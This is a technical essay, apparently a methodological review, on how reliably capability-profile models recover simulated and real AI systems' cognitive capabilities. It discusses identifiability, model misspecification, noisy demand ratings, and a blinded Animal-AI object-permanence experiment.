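| Instrumental reasoning | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
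| Episodic memory | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Social cognition | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Object permanence | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Worst dimension | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The mean correlation rises from 0.79 at τ = 0 to 0.84 at τ = 1, and the lowest correlation rises from 0.61 to 0.76. The whole gain comes from the three dimensions that nearly every item demands. The mean absolute error falls from 0.37 to 0.34 of a level. An analyst who ignored the results and gave every agent the prior mean would have a mean absolute error of about 0.64.

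Recovery of instrumental reasoning gets worse as the temperature rises, possibly because 93% of the items that require it do so only at level 1 or 2. At these low levels, it may seldom be the agent's weakest capability on an item, and the soft minimum gives little weight to the others.

Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 because the worst-recovered dimension did best at that value. Another criterion could have led to a different choice. At τ = 2, the mean correlation (0.85) and mean error (0.32) are both slightly better than at τ = 1, but mean contraction is better at τ = 1 (0.76, against 0.73 at τ = 2).

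### How much 20 agents can show

A correlation based on 20 agents is imprecise. Fisher's method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for correlations, gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.48 to 0.90 for a correlation of 0.76, and about 0.23 to 0.83 for a correlation of 0.61.

The overlap between these intervals makes the comparison look weaker than it is. The same 20 agents appear at every temperature, so an unusual profile tends to affect all the correlations for a dimension in the same direction. The argument about identifiability also predicts the improvement for the three most common dimensions. Contraction improved as well, for example from 0.39 at τ = 0 to 0.77 at τ = 1 for information integration and control.

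The choice between τ = 1 and τ = 2 has much less support. The worst correlation, for instrumental reasoning in both cases, was 0.76 at τ = 1 and 0.72 at τ = 2, and 20 agents are too few to establish a difference that small. The drop in that correlation from 0.89 at τ = 0 to 0.76 at τ = 1 may also be partly chance. In a simulation like this one, the squared correlation should roughly equal the average contraction. The contraction for instrumental reasoning fell only from 0.78 to 0.74, so the correlation should have fallen only from about 0.88 to 0.86.

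Because the agents are reused, any peculiarity of these 20 profiles affects the entire table. The researchers also chose the temperature τ by looking at the same agents whose recovery they report, which probably makes the figure of 0.76 slightly too favourable. A second set of agents, drawn after they chose τ, would have given a less biased estimate.

### The intercept and the overall level

The other identifiability problem is that the intercept can offset a profile's level. An agent with capabilities (4, 2) and an intercept of −1 has the same chance of success on every item as an agent with capabilities (3, 1) and an intercept of 0. On an item with demands 2 and 1, the first agent's margins are 2 and 1, which average 1.5, and the intercept lowers z to 0.5. The second agent's margins are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, so z is again 0.5 and both agents have a 62% chance. The soft minimum doesn't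 solve this, because adding 1 to every margin adds 1 to z at any temperature.

The intercept also changes what a capability level means. On items that demand only one capability, an agent with level 4 in that capability succeeds half the time at demand level 4 if the intercept is 0, but at demand level 3 if the intercept is −1.

Since the results cannot determine an agent's level, the inferred level depends on the prior. Prunty and colleagues gave the intercept a very wide prior, with a standard deviation of 5, so if every agent has its own intercept, the inference leaves each agent's level close to 3, the prior mean for capabilities. The true levels ranged from 2.29 to 3.58, and their correlation with the inferred levels was only 0.12, compared with 0.92 for shape.

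The researchers compared this with estimating a single intercept for all 20 agents and with giving the inference the true intercept. Using the true intercept is impossible with real systems, but it shows the best result one could hope for.

| Measure (τ = 1) | Separate intercepts | Shared intercept | True intercept given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation for shape | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Correlation for level | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
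| Effective dimensions (maximum 8) | 2.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Lowest contraction of any dimension | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation for job suitability | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Pairs of agents in the right order of suitability | 53% | 90% | 89% |

The number of effective dimensions measures how independent the analyst's uncertainties about the capabilities are. It would be 8 if the posterior had no correlations between capabilities, and 1 if they all moved together. With separate intercepts, a whole capability profile can shift up or down without changing any prediction, so the inferred capabilities largely move together.

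The job-suitability score is a weighted average of an agent's capabilities, with weights from a survey of employees. It depends heavily on level, so with separate intercepts it orders only 53% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

This failure is hard to detect from contraction. With separate intercepts, even the worst dimension had a contraction of 0.71, which looks respectable. The researchers drew the eight capabilities independently, so differences in overall level account for only an eighth of the variance in any one of them. An inference can therefore fail completely to recover the overall level and still recover each dimension fairly well.

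The shared intercept works because all the agents now have to shift together. If one agent passes more items than another, the difference has to come from their capabilities, because they have the same intercept. The prior then fixes the group's position by pulling the average of all 160 capabilities very close to 3.

This average is correct for the synthetic agents because the researchers drew them from that same prior. For real systems it is an assumption, and the six they profiled later also averaged 3.01. The correlation of 0.98 can't show whether such an assumption is right, because a shift shared by all agents doesn't change a correlation. Prunty and colleagues therefore warn against comparing overall levels between groups of systems analysed separately.

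### Constants fixed in advance

Two more constants could trade off against capability. The slope is how much a margin shrinks when demand rises by one level, and the weight is how strongly each dimension affects success. Prunty and colleagues set both to 1 for every dimension, arguing that a single agent's results cannot separate these constants from the agent's capabilities.

The slope and the capability are strictly inseparable only if a dimension always appears at the same demand level. At demand 1, capability 3 with a slope of 1 and capability 4 with a slope of 2 both give a margin of 2. At demand 2, the margins are 1 and 0, so one could distinguish the two pairs with enough results. This is harder when the range of demands is narrower, and language has an especially narrow range in this battery. The researchers suggest that a model fitted to many agents at once, which they have not yet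 built, could estimate such constants, with a different slope for each dimension if necessary.

Rating items by rubric removes an ambiguity that affects other models with several abilities. When a model infers from the results alone which abilities each item draws on, an analyst can replace the abilities with mixtures of them, adjust the items to match, and get the same predictions. Mathematically, this rotates the axes along which the model measures ability. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering* (2023) reports a simulation of such a model with three uncorrelated abilities. After a standard correction for the rotation, the inferred abilities matched the simulated ones, except that a sign could be reversed. Prunty and colleagues avoid the rotation problem because their rubrics specify what each item demands before any agent takes the test, but their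 method depends on the ratings being right, which their simulation assumes.

### The researchers' own verdict

Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 and the shared intercept because these settings made profiles easiest to identify on their battery. They had no evidence that real AI systems succeed and fail according to the same formula. Since the simulation and the inference used the same settings, they conclude that the analysis "establishes internal recoverability" but does not show that the model's assumptions are true. They leave it to future work to test whether performance on real tasks follows the same pooling rule.

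## Assumptions that the simulation shares with the analysis

Prunty and colleagues generated their synthetic agents' results with the same formula they used to analyse them. Applied mathematicians call this the "inverse crime". Colton and Kress, who use the term in a textbook on inverse scattering (inferring an object's shape from the waves it reflects), warn that it makes the inference trivial. *The inverse crime* (Wirgin, 2018) defends the practice. Both positions are largely right, because the warning applies when such an experiment succeeds and the defence when it fails.

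### What success shows

The objection to drawing conclusions from good recovery goes like this:

1. The analyst picks a measurement model and uses it to generate the synthetic agents' results.
2. The inference assumes the same model when it goes from results back to capabilities.
3. The assumed process therefore matches the true one by design, and nothing in the experiment could reveal a mismatch.
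4. A real system's results come from some other process, which nobody fully knows.
5. Good recovery therefore shows that the analyst can invert the model on this battery. It is not evidence that real systems obey the model.

*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) calls a simulator misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the distribution of the real data, and adds that realistic simulators are always misspecified to some degree. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) reports that inference gets worse gradually as the gap between simulator and reality widens. A slightly misspecified model may therefore still be useful, but an experiment without any misspecification can't show how much harm a given amount does.

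In *Simulations in Statistical Workflows*, Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev (2025) recommend these simulations only as a way to verify that a model and its algorithm work when their assumptions hold. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) likewise says that the results of simulation-based inference in science generally are conditional on the simulator, and that someone still has to test whether the simulator is adequate.

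### What failure shows

If a method can't recover the capabilities of agents that satisfy all its assumptions, there is no reason to trust it on agents that might not. This is clearest when the problem is identifiability, meaning that the model makes the same predictions for two different profiles. The analysis then can't tell the profiles apart, whatever process produced the results. So when the analysis recovered almost nothing about the synthetic agents' level because of separate intercepts, Prunty and colleagues could conclude that the same would happen with real systems without knowing how those systems behave.

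Wirgin's defence of the inverse crime relies on failures of this kind. In his example, an analyst tries to locate a flat mirror from how it reflects a wave of a single frequency. Even if the same exact formula generates and analyses the data, infinitely many positions fit, spaced half a wavelength apart. Committing the inverse crime therefore reveals a real defect in the measurement. It also suggests repeating the measurement at another frequency as a solution, because only the true position fits at every frequency.

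However, a failure counts only if it happens near the profiles of the systems the analyst cares about. Säilynoja and colleagues give an example in which calibration checks across the whole prior showed a problem, but checks around the observed data did not.

Wirgin also objects to the advice that the generating and analysing models should have no connection. In his example, fitting a straight line to data that follow a quadratic formula gives a single wrong answer, whose error grows with the quadratic term. He concludes that anyone who wants accurate recovery shouldn't use unconnected models. But an evaluator of AI systems needs to measure this error, because real results come from an unknown process, as Wirgin says of real data.

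Researchers can measure the effect of a shared assumption by deliberately breaking the match between the simulation and the analysis. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) does this by changing the structure of the process (removing cells from the core of simulated tumours), adding more noise than the simulator assumes, and using stars from a population unlike the one in the prior. Researchers could similarly break four shared assumptions in Prunty and colleagues' experiment. Prunty and colleagues' appendices discuss some of these assumptions but report none of the four robustness simulations described below.

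### The pooling rule

Prunty and colleagues chose the soft minimum with τ = 1 for convenience, because it gave good recovery. In educational testing, convenience favors compensatory models, in which a strong skill can make up for a weak one. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) notes that non-compensatory models are harder to estimate accurately. Testers commonly use compensatory models even for skills that don't compensate for each other.

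Assuming the wrong rule for how capabilities combine can badly distort a profile. Suppose an agent has memory 4 and planning 0, and takes many items that demand level 2 of both, so its margins are 2 and −2. If success depends only on the lower margin, its chance of success is 0.12. An analyst who assumes that the margins are averaged would read 0.12 as an average margin of −2 and infer that the two capabilities add up to 0, when they actually add up to 4. If the analyst already knows from other items that memory is 4, they would estimate planning at −4 instead of 0.

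The table extends the example to other combinations of rules. It gives the planning level the analyst would infer, assuming that memory is known to be 4 and that there are enough items to rule out chance. The correct level is always 0.

| Rule that produced the results | Analyst assumes averaging | Analyst assumes soft minimum, τ = 1 | Analyst assumes weakest ability only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
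| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | −2.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Weakest ability only | −4.0 | −0.7 | 0 |

The analysis gives the right answer whenever the analyst assumes the rule the agent follows. Prunty and colleagues' experiment tests only cases where the assumed and true rules match, at five temperatures, which leaves 20 of the 25 possible combinations of temperatures untested.

The example offers some support for their choice, since a compromise rule is at most 1.4 levels off here, while averaging can be off by 4. Unfortunately, if real systems can compensate for their weaknesses, the error of 1.4 makes the weakest capability look better than it is.

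Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi (2025), in *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT*, measured this kind of distortion in a large simulation. They created a million learners with two independent skills, each with a standard deviation of 1, and 120 problems, 100 of which required both skills. The chance of solving such a problem was the product of the chances for each skill, so a weak skill lowered it however strong the other was. They then fitted a compensatory model, which adds the skills together.

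The errors were largest for learners with uneven skills. Among learners in the top quarter on one skill and the bottom quarter on the other, the model underestimated the stronger skill by 0.39 or 0.44 on average, depending on which skill it was. Its estimates of the weaker skill were almost exactly right. For learners in the top quarter on both skills, they were only about 0.05 too low.

The fitted model underestimates the stronger skill because it attributes some failures to the wrong skill. On a problem that is easy in skill 1 but hard in skill 2, most learners' success depends on skill 2, so the model gives that skill most of the weight. A learner who is strong in skill 2 but very weak in skill 1 often fails the problem because of skill 1. The model predicted a pass, and it attributes the failure mostly to skill 2.

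Averaging errors over all learners can hide the effect of using the wrong model. According to Tamano and colleagues, DeMars found in 2016 that the right and wrong models had very similar average errors, especially when the skills were correlated. In 2018, Buchholz and Hartig looked at learners with one strong and one weak skill and found substantial underestimation. This matters for AI systems because their profiles may be much more uneven than people's. For example, Prunty and colleagues put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 6.25 for semantic memory and 0.27 for object permanence.

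The usual measure of uncertainty doesn't reveal that the model is wrong either. Tamano and colleagues compared the variances that an analyst unaware of the error would report for the problems' difficulties and weights with variances that allow for the wrong model. The two sets differed by less than 1.5% on average. Tamano and colleagues reasonably take this as good news, since the analyst doesn't also misjudge the precision, but it also means that the reported precision looks normal despite the error.

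These figures don't apply directly to capability profiles. Tamano and colleagues' fit could adjust the difficulty and weights of each problem, which probably absorbed some of the mismatch. Prunty and colleagues fix the demands and weights in advance, so more of the mismatch could affect the capability estimates. Their error is also likely to be in the opposite direction if real systems compensate more than τ = 1 allows. Tamano and colleagues expect the weaker skill to be overestimated in that case, as it is in the table, but they haven't tested this.

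The remedy is to simulate agents at each temperature and fit the model to their results using every other temperature. It would also be worth simulating a mixture of rules. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that tasks differ: careful planning can make up for a poor memory for intentions, but excellent spatial reasoning won't let someone drive if they don't remember how. Yet their model uses one temperature for all 19,535 items. The robustness tables in their appendix vary how a finished profile translates into a suitability score for a job, not the temperature.

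### One intercept for every agent

All 20 synthetic agents had the same intercept, and the analysis that recovered their levels well assumed this. Prunty and colleagues never simulated agents with different intercepts.

Real systems might differ in this respect, because one may often refuse harmless questions or answer in a format that the scoring program can't read. Prunty and colleagues' analysis ignores missing responses, but their appendix lists 19,535 results for each of the six systems, so any refusals or unreadable answers presumably counted as failures.

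If these failures worked like a lower intercept, the analysis would get the shape of the system's profile right but put its level too low. Four of the six systems have average levels between 2.58 and 2.88, so a shift of just 0.3 could change their order. A shift of that size would lower a 50% chance of passing an item only to 43%.

Formatting errors could also distort the shape of a profile. Suppose that the scoring program can't read 10% of a system's correct answers, regardless of the question. On an item with a margin of 4, the chance of a recorded pass falls from 98% to 88%, which corresponds to a margin of only 2 in the logistic formula. On an item with a margin of 0, the chance falls from 50% to 45%, and the apparent margin is −0.2. The errors therefore lower the apparent margin most where the true margin is largest. A separate intercept for each system wouldn't fix this, because the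 shift isn't constant. Burden and colleagues' layout for the Animal-AI Olympics includes a noise level that could account for some of these failures, but Prunty and colleagues' formula has no such term.

A better test would give the synthetic agents different intercepts, make some of them lose a random share of their correct answers, and then apply the same shared-intercept analysis. The levels of the 20 agents have a standard deviation of about 0.34. If their intercepts varied just as much, independently of level, the intercepts would account for roughly half of the variance in the inferred levels, and the correlation with the true levels would fall from 0.98 to about 0.7.

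For real systems, evaluators can also count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. If both are rare, this worry mostly goes away.

### Demand ratings taken as exact

The simulation used the averaged demand ratings to generate results, and the analysis used the same ratings to interpret those results, so every rating was correct by definition within the experiment. In reality, the two language models that rated the items often disagreed. Even for the capabilities that Prunty and colleagues kept, the rank correlations between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 (mental simulation) to 0.81 (theory of mind).

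Prunty and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to small differences in how the two models use the scale, rather than to random noise. For example, GPT-4o gave higher ratings for cognitive flexibility, and Gemini 3 Flash for semantic memory. This can't be the whole explanation. If one model had rated every item one level higher than the other did, the rank correlation would be 1. For cognitive flexibility it was 0.40, so the models also disagreed about which items were more demanding.

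Averaging the ratings helps, but not enough to make them exact. If two raters' errors are independent and their ratings correlate at r, the share of the variance in the average that isn't noise is:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

For language, where the correlation was 0.46, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.63, so more than a third of the variation in the averaged ratings would be noise. This is approximate because the formula isn't meant for rank correlations. Some of the merged dimensions should be more reliable because they average over several capabilities as well as two raters. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes don't lower the correlation.

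Noise in the ratings pulls the capability estimates towards the demand levels in the battery. Suppose a group of items demands only one capability and all are rated 2, but half really demand level 1 and half demand level 3. An agent at level 5 passes 93% of them, and an analyst who trusts the ratings infers a level of 4.6. An agent at level −1 passes 7%, and the analyst infers −0.6. Testing the agents on more items of this kind doesn't help, because the error comes from the ratings and not from chance. When items demand several capabilities, wrong ratings can also lead the analyst to blame a failure on the wrong capability.

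To find out how much this matters, the researchers could generate results from one set of demands and give the analysis another. As a first attempt, they could simulate with GPT-4o's ratings and analyse with Gemini's, since they already have both. They could also add random errors about as large as the disagreements between the raters. Neither test would catch mistakes that both raters share.

### Synthetic agents unlike the real systems

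The six systems that Prunty and colleagues later profiled are quite different from the synthetic agents, whose true levels came from a prior with mean 3.0 and standard deviation 0.8. The table gives the estimates for the six systems and the range of true levels among the 20 synthetic agents.

| Dimension | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | o4-mini | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Synthetic agents |
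|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information integration and control | 4.90 | 5.06 | 2.92 | 2.21 | 4.19 | 2.91 | 1.14 to 4.14 |
| Language | 5.03 | 4.96 | 2.90 | 4.93 | 2.22 | 4.07 | 1.11 to 4.46 |
| Semantic memory | 6.25 | 6.12 | 6.34 | 5.73 | 6.17 | 2.95 | 1.81 to 4.26 |
| Action planning and simulation | 4.25 | 2.37 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 1.34 | 2.31 | 1.24 to 4.09 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.71 | 2.05 | 1.30 | −0.51 | 1.98 to 4.35 |
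| Episodic memory | 2.67 | 2.93 | 3.23 | 2.98 | 4.51 | 3.06 | 1.86 to 4.39 |
| Social cognition | 4.79 | 4.18 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 2.59 | 4.32 | 1.99 to 4.44 |
| Object permanence | 0.27 | 0.11 | −0.10 | 0.19 | −0.34 | 1.58 | 1.08 to 4.60 |

The six systems average 5.59 for semantic memory and 0.29 for object permanence. Both are more than three standard deviations from the prior mean, in opposite directions. Of the 48 estimates, 25 lie outside the range of the synthetic agents on the same dimension. The recovery experiment was meant to justify all 48, but it provides little evidence of how well the method works for these 25.

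The inference seems to work less well on the real systems. On average, they have 5.2 effective dimensions out of eight, compared with 6.7 for the synthetic agents under the same settings. The least informative dimension has an average contraction of 0.65, compared with 0.81 in the simulation. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the posterior correlation between one pair of capabilities reaches 0.88 in absolute value, so the results hardly separate the two.

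Even a narrow posterior can be misleading this far from the prior mean. No item in the battery reaches a demand of 5, so for a system with excellent semantic memory the results may mainly put a lower limit on that capability. Suppose the results showed only that the level was at least 5.6. The posterior would then be the part of the prior above 5.6, with a mean of 5.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The contraction would be 0.94, even though the results gave no information about how far above 5.6 the level was. The actual posteriors for the five systems with high semantic memory have standard deviations of 0.37 to 0.41, and some of that apparent precision may come from the prior.

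The extreme estimates could also result from errors in the other assumptions. The prior pulls every estimate towards 3, so it takes a lot of evidence to push one below 0.3. Prunty and colleagues interpret the low estimates for object permanence as a real weakness, and they may be right. But if the items that require object permanence are hard for some reason the ratings don't capture, failures caused by that difficulty would also lower the object permanence estimates.

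A simple remedy is to simulate agents with the real systems' estimated profiles, much as the study of language models as graders did with its own estimates. Säilynoja and colleagues' method is more rigorous. To apply it here, the analyst would draw a profile from, say, Gemini 3.1 Pro's posterior, use it to simulate a second run through the battery, infer the profile from the real and simulated results together, and check the ranks as in ordinary simulation-based calibration. In one of their case studies, a model of 50 groups with five observations each, this method found a fault that checks across the whole prior had missed because the fault affected only a small region.

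Re-simulating around the real estimates corrects only the choice of agents, because the analyst's formula still generates the new results. The tests with other pooling rules, varying intercepts and noisy ratings would therefore also need to use these more realistic profiles. For example, an error in the pooling rule might have little effect on the estimates for a synthetic agent whose capabilities are all close to 3, but a much larger effect for a system with semantic memory at 6 and object permanence near 0.

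## Recovery from agents designed by someone else

In the simulations proposed above, the analyst would choose which shared assumption to break, one at a time. Burden and colleagues gave up that choice in their object-permanence experiment by splitting into two teams. Team A wrote rules for 30 synthetic agents and generated their results. Team B built a measurement layout and inferred each agent's capabilities from its passes and failures, without seeing the rules or knowing exactly what types of agent to expect. Team B's inferences could therefore go wrong in ways the team had not planned.

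### The tasks

*Evaluating object permanence in embodied agents using the animal-AI environment* introduced O-PIAAGETS, a large collection of tasks for the Animal-AI arena. Burden and colleagues selected 2,188 of these tasks for the battery, many modelled on experiments with animals.

In a cup task, based on a test for primates, the agent watches a reward drop behind one of three barriers and has to take a ramp to reach it. An agent that takes the wrong ramp can't go back, so it can't find the reward by trial and error. Grid tasks extend this idea to 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor. In a chick task, based on a test for day-old chicks, the reward rolls away from the agent and the lights go out. In the dark, the reward swerves behind a barrier on one side. When the lights come back on, the agent can't see the reward, but only one barrier could be hiding it.

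Most of the battery consists of controls, which don't require object permanence but make triangulation possible. In the cup controls, for example, the reward stays visible.

| Task type | Tasks that need object permanence | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cup | 359 | 239 |
| Grid | 191 | 239 |
| Chick | 36 | 1,195 |
| Basic navigation, lava and ramps | 0 | 521 |

These published counts add up to 2,780, not 2,188. The number of chick controls is probably wrong. One of Team A's agents passes all the basic and chick tasks and nothing else, and its success rate is 53%. That rate fits about 600 chick controls, which would also bring the sum to about 2,188.

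### The agents

No agent ever moved through the arena. Each one is a rule that gives a probability of passing for every task. There are four kinds:

- Five reference agents set a standard. One passes everything, three pass 90%, 50% or 10% of tasks at random, and one roughly imitates an agent wandering about.
- Eleven agents have object permanence but a single weakness, which Burden and colleagues call an Achilles heel. Agent 6, for instance, passes 95% of tasks without lava and 10% of tasks with lava.
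- Twelve context-specific agents can handle some task types but not others.
- Two imitators, or "fraudsters", have no object permanence. They go to the place where they last saw the reward.

The rules don't use Team B's formulas. Agent 11, which has poor eyesight, passes 10% of the tasks with the smallest rewards, and its pass rate rises in steps to 90% for tasks with large rewards. Some rules also depend on things that Team B's layout doesn't contain. For example, Agent 8 usually fails when a barrier is bright green.

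### The layout

Team B's layout has seven capabilities, a bias towards the left or right, and a noise level. Writing σ for the logistic function, its main formulas are:

ramps = ramp ability if there is a ramp, otherwise 1

flat ground = σ(navigation ability − distance + side bias × side)

vision = σ(visual ability − (5 − reward size))

memory = σ(memory ability − time hidden)

object permanence = memory × σ(object-permanence ability − positions × time hidden)

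P(success) = object permanence × vision × flat ground × ramps × lava × platforms

Lava and platforms work like ramps. "Side" is −1 for a reward on the left, 0 for one in the middle and 1 for one on the right, and "positions" is the number of places where the reward could be. If nothing hides the reward, the object-permanence term is 1. In an appendix, the length of time the reward is hidden is replaced in that term with its maximum, 4. The noise level works as in the layout for the Animal-AI Olympics.

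Team B multiplied the terms, as in that layout, because strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another. If agent 6 has a 95% chance of seeing the reward and a 95% chance of remembering it, but only a 10% chance of getting past the lava, its chance of success should be about 9%. Averaging the three would give 67%.

Multiplying the probabilities also means that several moderate weaknesses can together make failure likely. An agent whose vision, memory and navigation exactly match the demands has a 50% chance on each, but only a 12.5% chance of passing the task. So when one demand equals the agent's capability level, the agent passes half the time only if the task's other demands are easy for it.

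The description of the battery lists 14 features, but the layout uses only nine, leaving out the colour of the barriers, for example. According to Burden and colleagues, Team B either hadn't noticed the missing features or hadn't thought of them as possible causes of success and failure. Evaluators of real systems will make the same kind of mistake, which Prunty and colleagues' simulation did not allow for.

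### How much Team B recovered

The layout worked well on many of the agents with a single weakness, even though their rules had a different form from its formulas. Agent 11's rule gives a 50% chance of success at reward size 1.5. Team B's formula treats this size as a demand of 3.5, and the inferred visual ability was 3.6. The fit is imperfect at size 3, where the rule gives 90% and the formula about 83%. Agent 6's inferred lava ability was 0.08, close to its 10% pass rate on tasks with lava. Team B also found the agents that strongly favoured the right or the left.

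Burden and colleagues say that the method described the agent correctly in about 75% of cases, which would be 22 or 23 agents. The figure rests on their judgement, since they compared verbal descriptions and coloured the matches on a scale from green to red. They also say they recovered the context-specific agents only partially and the imitators not at all. Even if all 16 reference and single-weakness agents count as correct, they make up only 53% of the total, so to reach 75% Burden and colleagues must also have counted about half of the context-specific agents as correct.

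They also calculated the root mean squared error for each capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, for all 30 agents and for the 13 whose rules use only features in the layout. The last column shows the error for the other 17, which can be calculated from the first two columns.

| Capability | All 30 agents | 13 agents built from the layout's features | Other 17 agents (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
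| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Lava | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

The error for object permanence falls by more than half when the layout contains the right features. But for those 13 agents, the error for ramps is still 0.27, the error for memory is no lower than for the whole group, and the error for vision is much higher, at 0.24 instead of 0.16. Burden and colleagues are therefore too generous when they conclude that the model was accurate for these agents.

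Agents that fail at random are a likely cause of the errors in vision. The 13 agents probably include the wandering agent and the two that pass 50% and 10% of tasks regardless of what the task contains. The inferred visual abilities of these three agents are 2.9, 2.9 and 4.0 on a scale from 0 to 6, with standard deviations of 1.6 or 1.7. A uniform prior over that scale has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.7, so Team B learned almost nothing from the results about how well these agents see. If Team A set their true vision at one end of the scale, the estimates would be wrong by about half its length. Three errors of that size among 13 agents would by themselves produce an overall error of 0.24.

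It is hard to say more because Burden and colleagues don't list the true levels. Team A's rules mostly give pass rates, which somebody had to translate into levels for seven capabilities. Without the true levels, we also have no baseline for the errors. If the levels were spread evenly between 0 and 1, giving every agent the average level would produce an error of 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 for object permanence. If half the agents were at 0 and half at 1, the same method would produce an error of 0.50, and 0.28 would be a real improvement.

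### A task type mistaken for a weakness

Agent 23 passes all basic and cup tasks and fails all others. (The main text gives it a 10% pass rate on the others, but the list of agents gives that rate for agent 24, a less reliable version of agent 23.) Team B concluded that agent 23 had weak object permanence and trouble with platforms.

The cup tasks are the only object-permanence tasks in the battery without platforms, so an agent that can do only cup tasks gets much the same results as one that can't handle platforms. Burden and colleagues call Team B's reading "not an unreasonable assessment" and trace the error to the layout, which didn't include the task type. But adding the task type would only have given Team B two explanations that fit equally well. Team B would have needed a cup task with a platform to decide between them.

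The verdict of weak object permanence has a different cause. Team B apparently read an uncertain estimate as a low one. Agent 23's inferred level was 33, compared with 50 for the agent that passes everything, but its standard deviation was 11. A uniform distribution from 14 to 52 has the same mean and standard deviation. Judging by the posterior, then, the agent's object permanence seems to be at least moderate and could be perfect. This makes sense, because once platforms explain the failures, those failures are no longer evidence about object permanence.

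Inferring the wrong cause did not hurt predictions within the battery. On tasks held back from the inference, the mean squared difference between agent 23's predicted chance of success and its actual result was 0.012, compared with 0.250 for always predicting its average success rate. The error would matter on a cup task with a platform, where the layout would predict failure but agent 23 should pass.

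Similar mix-ups probably explain much of the large error for ramps. Cup and grid tasks always contain ramps. Two agents that fail both task types got ramp abilities of 0.01 and 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Memory or object permanence

Agent 17 has object permanence but a poor memory, so it struggles when the reward stays hidden for long. Team B noticed the memory problem but also reported slightly weak object permanence. The inferred level was 28, little more than half the perfect agent's, with a standard deviation of only 0.4.

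The layout makes this mistake easy because it multiplies memory by a second term to get the chance of success at object permanence, so a failure after a long wait can lower the estimate of either. The formula in the main text makes the problem worse, since hiding the object for longer raises the demand on both.

More careful tasks could separate memory problems from weak object permanence. If the reward is always hidden for four seconds, an agent whose only problem is memory should do equally well with 4 holes and with 12. In the layout, weak object permanence makes 12 holes harder than 4.

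Agent 18 shows that this solution depends on what object permanence means. The agent does worse when there are more places to search, and Team A described it as having object permanence but being easily confused. In Team B's layout, keeping track of more places requires more object permanence, so the inferred level was lower, at 36. Burden and colleagues call this a plausible inference. Psychologists usually treat object permanence as something a subject has or lacks, whereas Team B measured it in seconds multiplied by positions. The two teams disagreed partly about the agent and partly about the definition of object permanence, and an error score doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each.

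### Imitating object permanence

Agents 15 and 16 go to the place where they last saw the reward. In the cup and grid tasks the reward is still there, so the strategy works. It also works in the controls. But in some chick tasks the reward has moved in the dark, and an agent that follows this strategy walks into lava.

Agent 15 passes every task on which the strategy works and fails the others. Agent 16 is less predictable, passing 95% of the tasks on which the strategy works and 25% of the others. Team B concluded that both have object permanence. It described agent 15 as a high performer with no specific weakness, and agent 16 as slightly biased to the left.

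The analysis wrongly assigned both imitators an object-permanence level of 50, the same as the agent that passes everything, with almost no uncertainty. (The published upper limit for this scale is 48.4, so the actual limit must have been a little higher.) The standard deviation was 1.5 or less, compared with about 14 for a uniform prior over the scale, which makes the contraction 0.99.

Only 36 of the 2,188 tasks (1.6%) are object-permanence tasks of the type that can expose the imitators, and not all 36 do. Agent 15's overall success rate rounds to 99%, so it failed between 11 and 32 tasks, too few to lower its average by much.

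Even a few exposing tasks can provide strong evidence if the analyst considers imitation as an alternative. Suppose that an agent passes one of four exposing tasks. The probability of this result is about 0.0005 for a genuine agent that passes 95% of all tasks, and about 0.42 for agent 16. The result therefore favours imitation by nearly 900 to 1. The other two thousand or so tasks don't change this ratio, because both kinds of agent pass them equally often.

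Team B's layout couldn't use this evidence because it had no feature for whether the reward was still where the agent last saw it. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. That could work, but someone has to choose the weight. If the layout included the missing feature and a bias towards the last-seen location, the weight would follow from Bayes' rule. More tasks in which the reward moves out of sight would also help, especially with agents that fail some tasks for other reasons.

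Both solutions require someone to think of the strategy first. Evaluators can look for such gaps by writing simple strategies as programs and running them on the battery before testing any real system. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* compares trained agents with children, random agents and programs of this kind. If a program without object permanence passes nearly every task, a high score on the battery is weak evidence of object permanence.

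The imitators also affect how to interpret the figure of 75%. Besides them, Team A classed only the wandering agent and the one that passes 10% of tasks at random as definitely lacking object permanence, and any method would notice that something is wrong with those. The imitators were the only two agents that lacked the capability altogether and still did well, and Team B got both wrong. These two agents matter more than most of the other 28 to an evaluator who wants to know whether a successful system really has a capability.

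### What blinding prevented

If Team B had known the rules, it could have built the layout around them, perhaps without meaning to. It would have included the colour of the barriers and probably the last-seen location. The errors would have been smaller, but the experiment would have been less informative about what happens when analysts don't know how a system works.

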